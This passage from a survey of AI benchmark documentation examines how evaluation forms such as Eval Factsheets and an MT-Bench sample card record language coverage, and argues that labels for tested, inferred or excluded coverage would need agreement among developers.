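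Other forms omit language or record it only in part. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a 27-question questionnaire from Meta, has an entry for whether the input is text, images or sound but none for its language. In its sample card for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, "Limited to English" appears only in the list of known limitations. In the catalogue form that *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources* (2022) describes, people choose languages from a list that a computer can sort, but they mention dialect or code-switching in comments, which it can't sort.

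None of these forms has a field for marking coverage as tested, inferred or excluded. The nearest thing is McMillan-Major and Bender's rule that writers must say when they don't know something. Researchers sometimes follow such advice. *Interpreting Indirect Answers to Yes-No Questions in Multiple Languages* (2023) tags its Bangla as *bn-BD* and its Persian as *fa-IR*, and states that its variety of Hindi can't be identified because the Hindi came from Twitter.

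A new form may not help, since people often leave forms empty. Reuel and colleagues found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation their scheme asks for, and they argue that hand-filled forms have had little uptake. Mashwara's table would already fit their scheme, because each entry could be a "split", their term for a part of a benchmark with its own score, and the run records accept extra labelled values such as "script: Latin". Developers would first have to agree on the labels.
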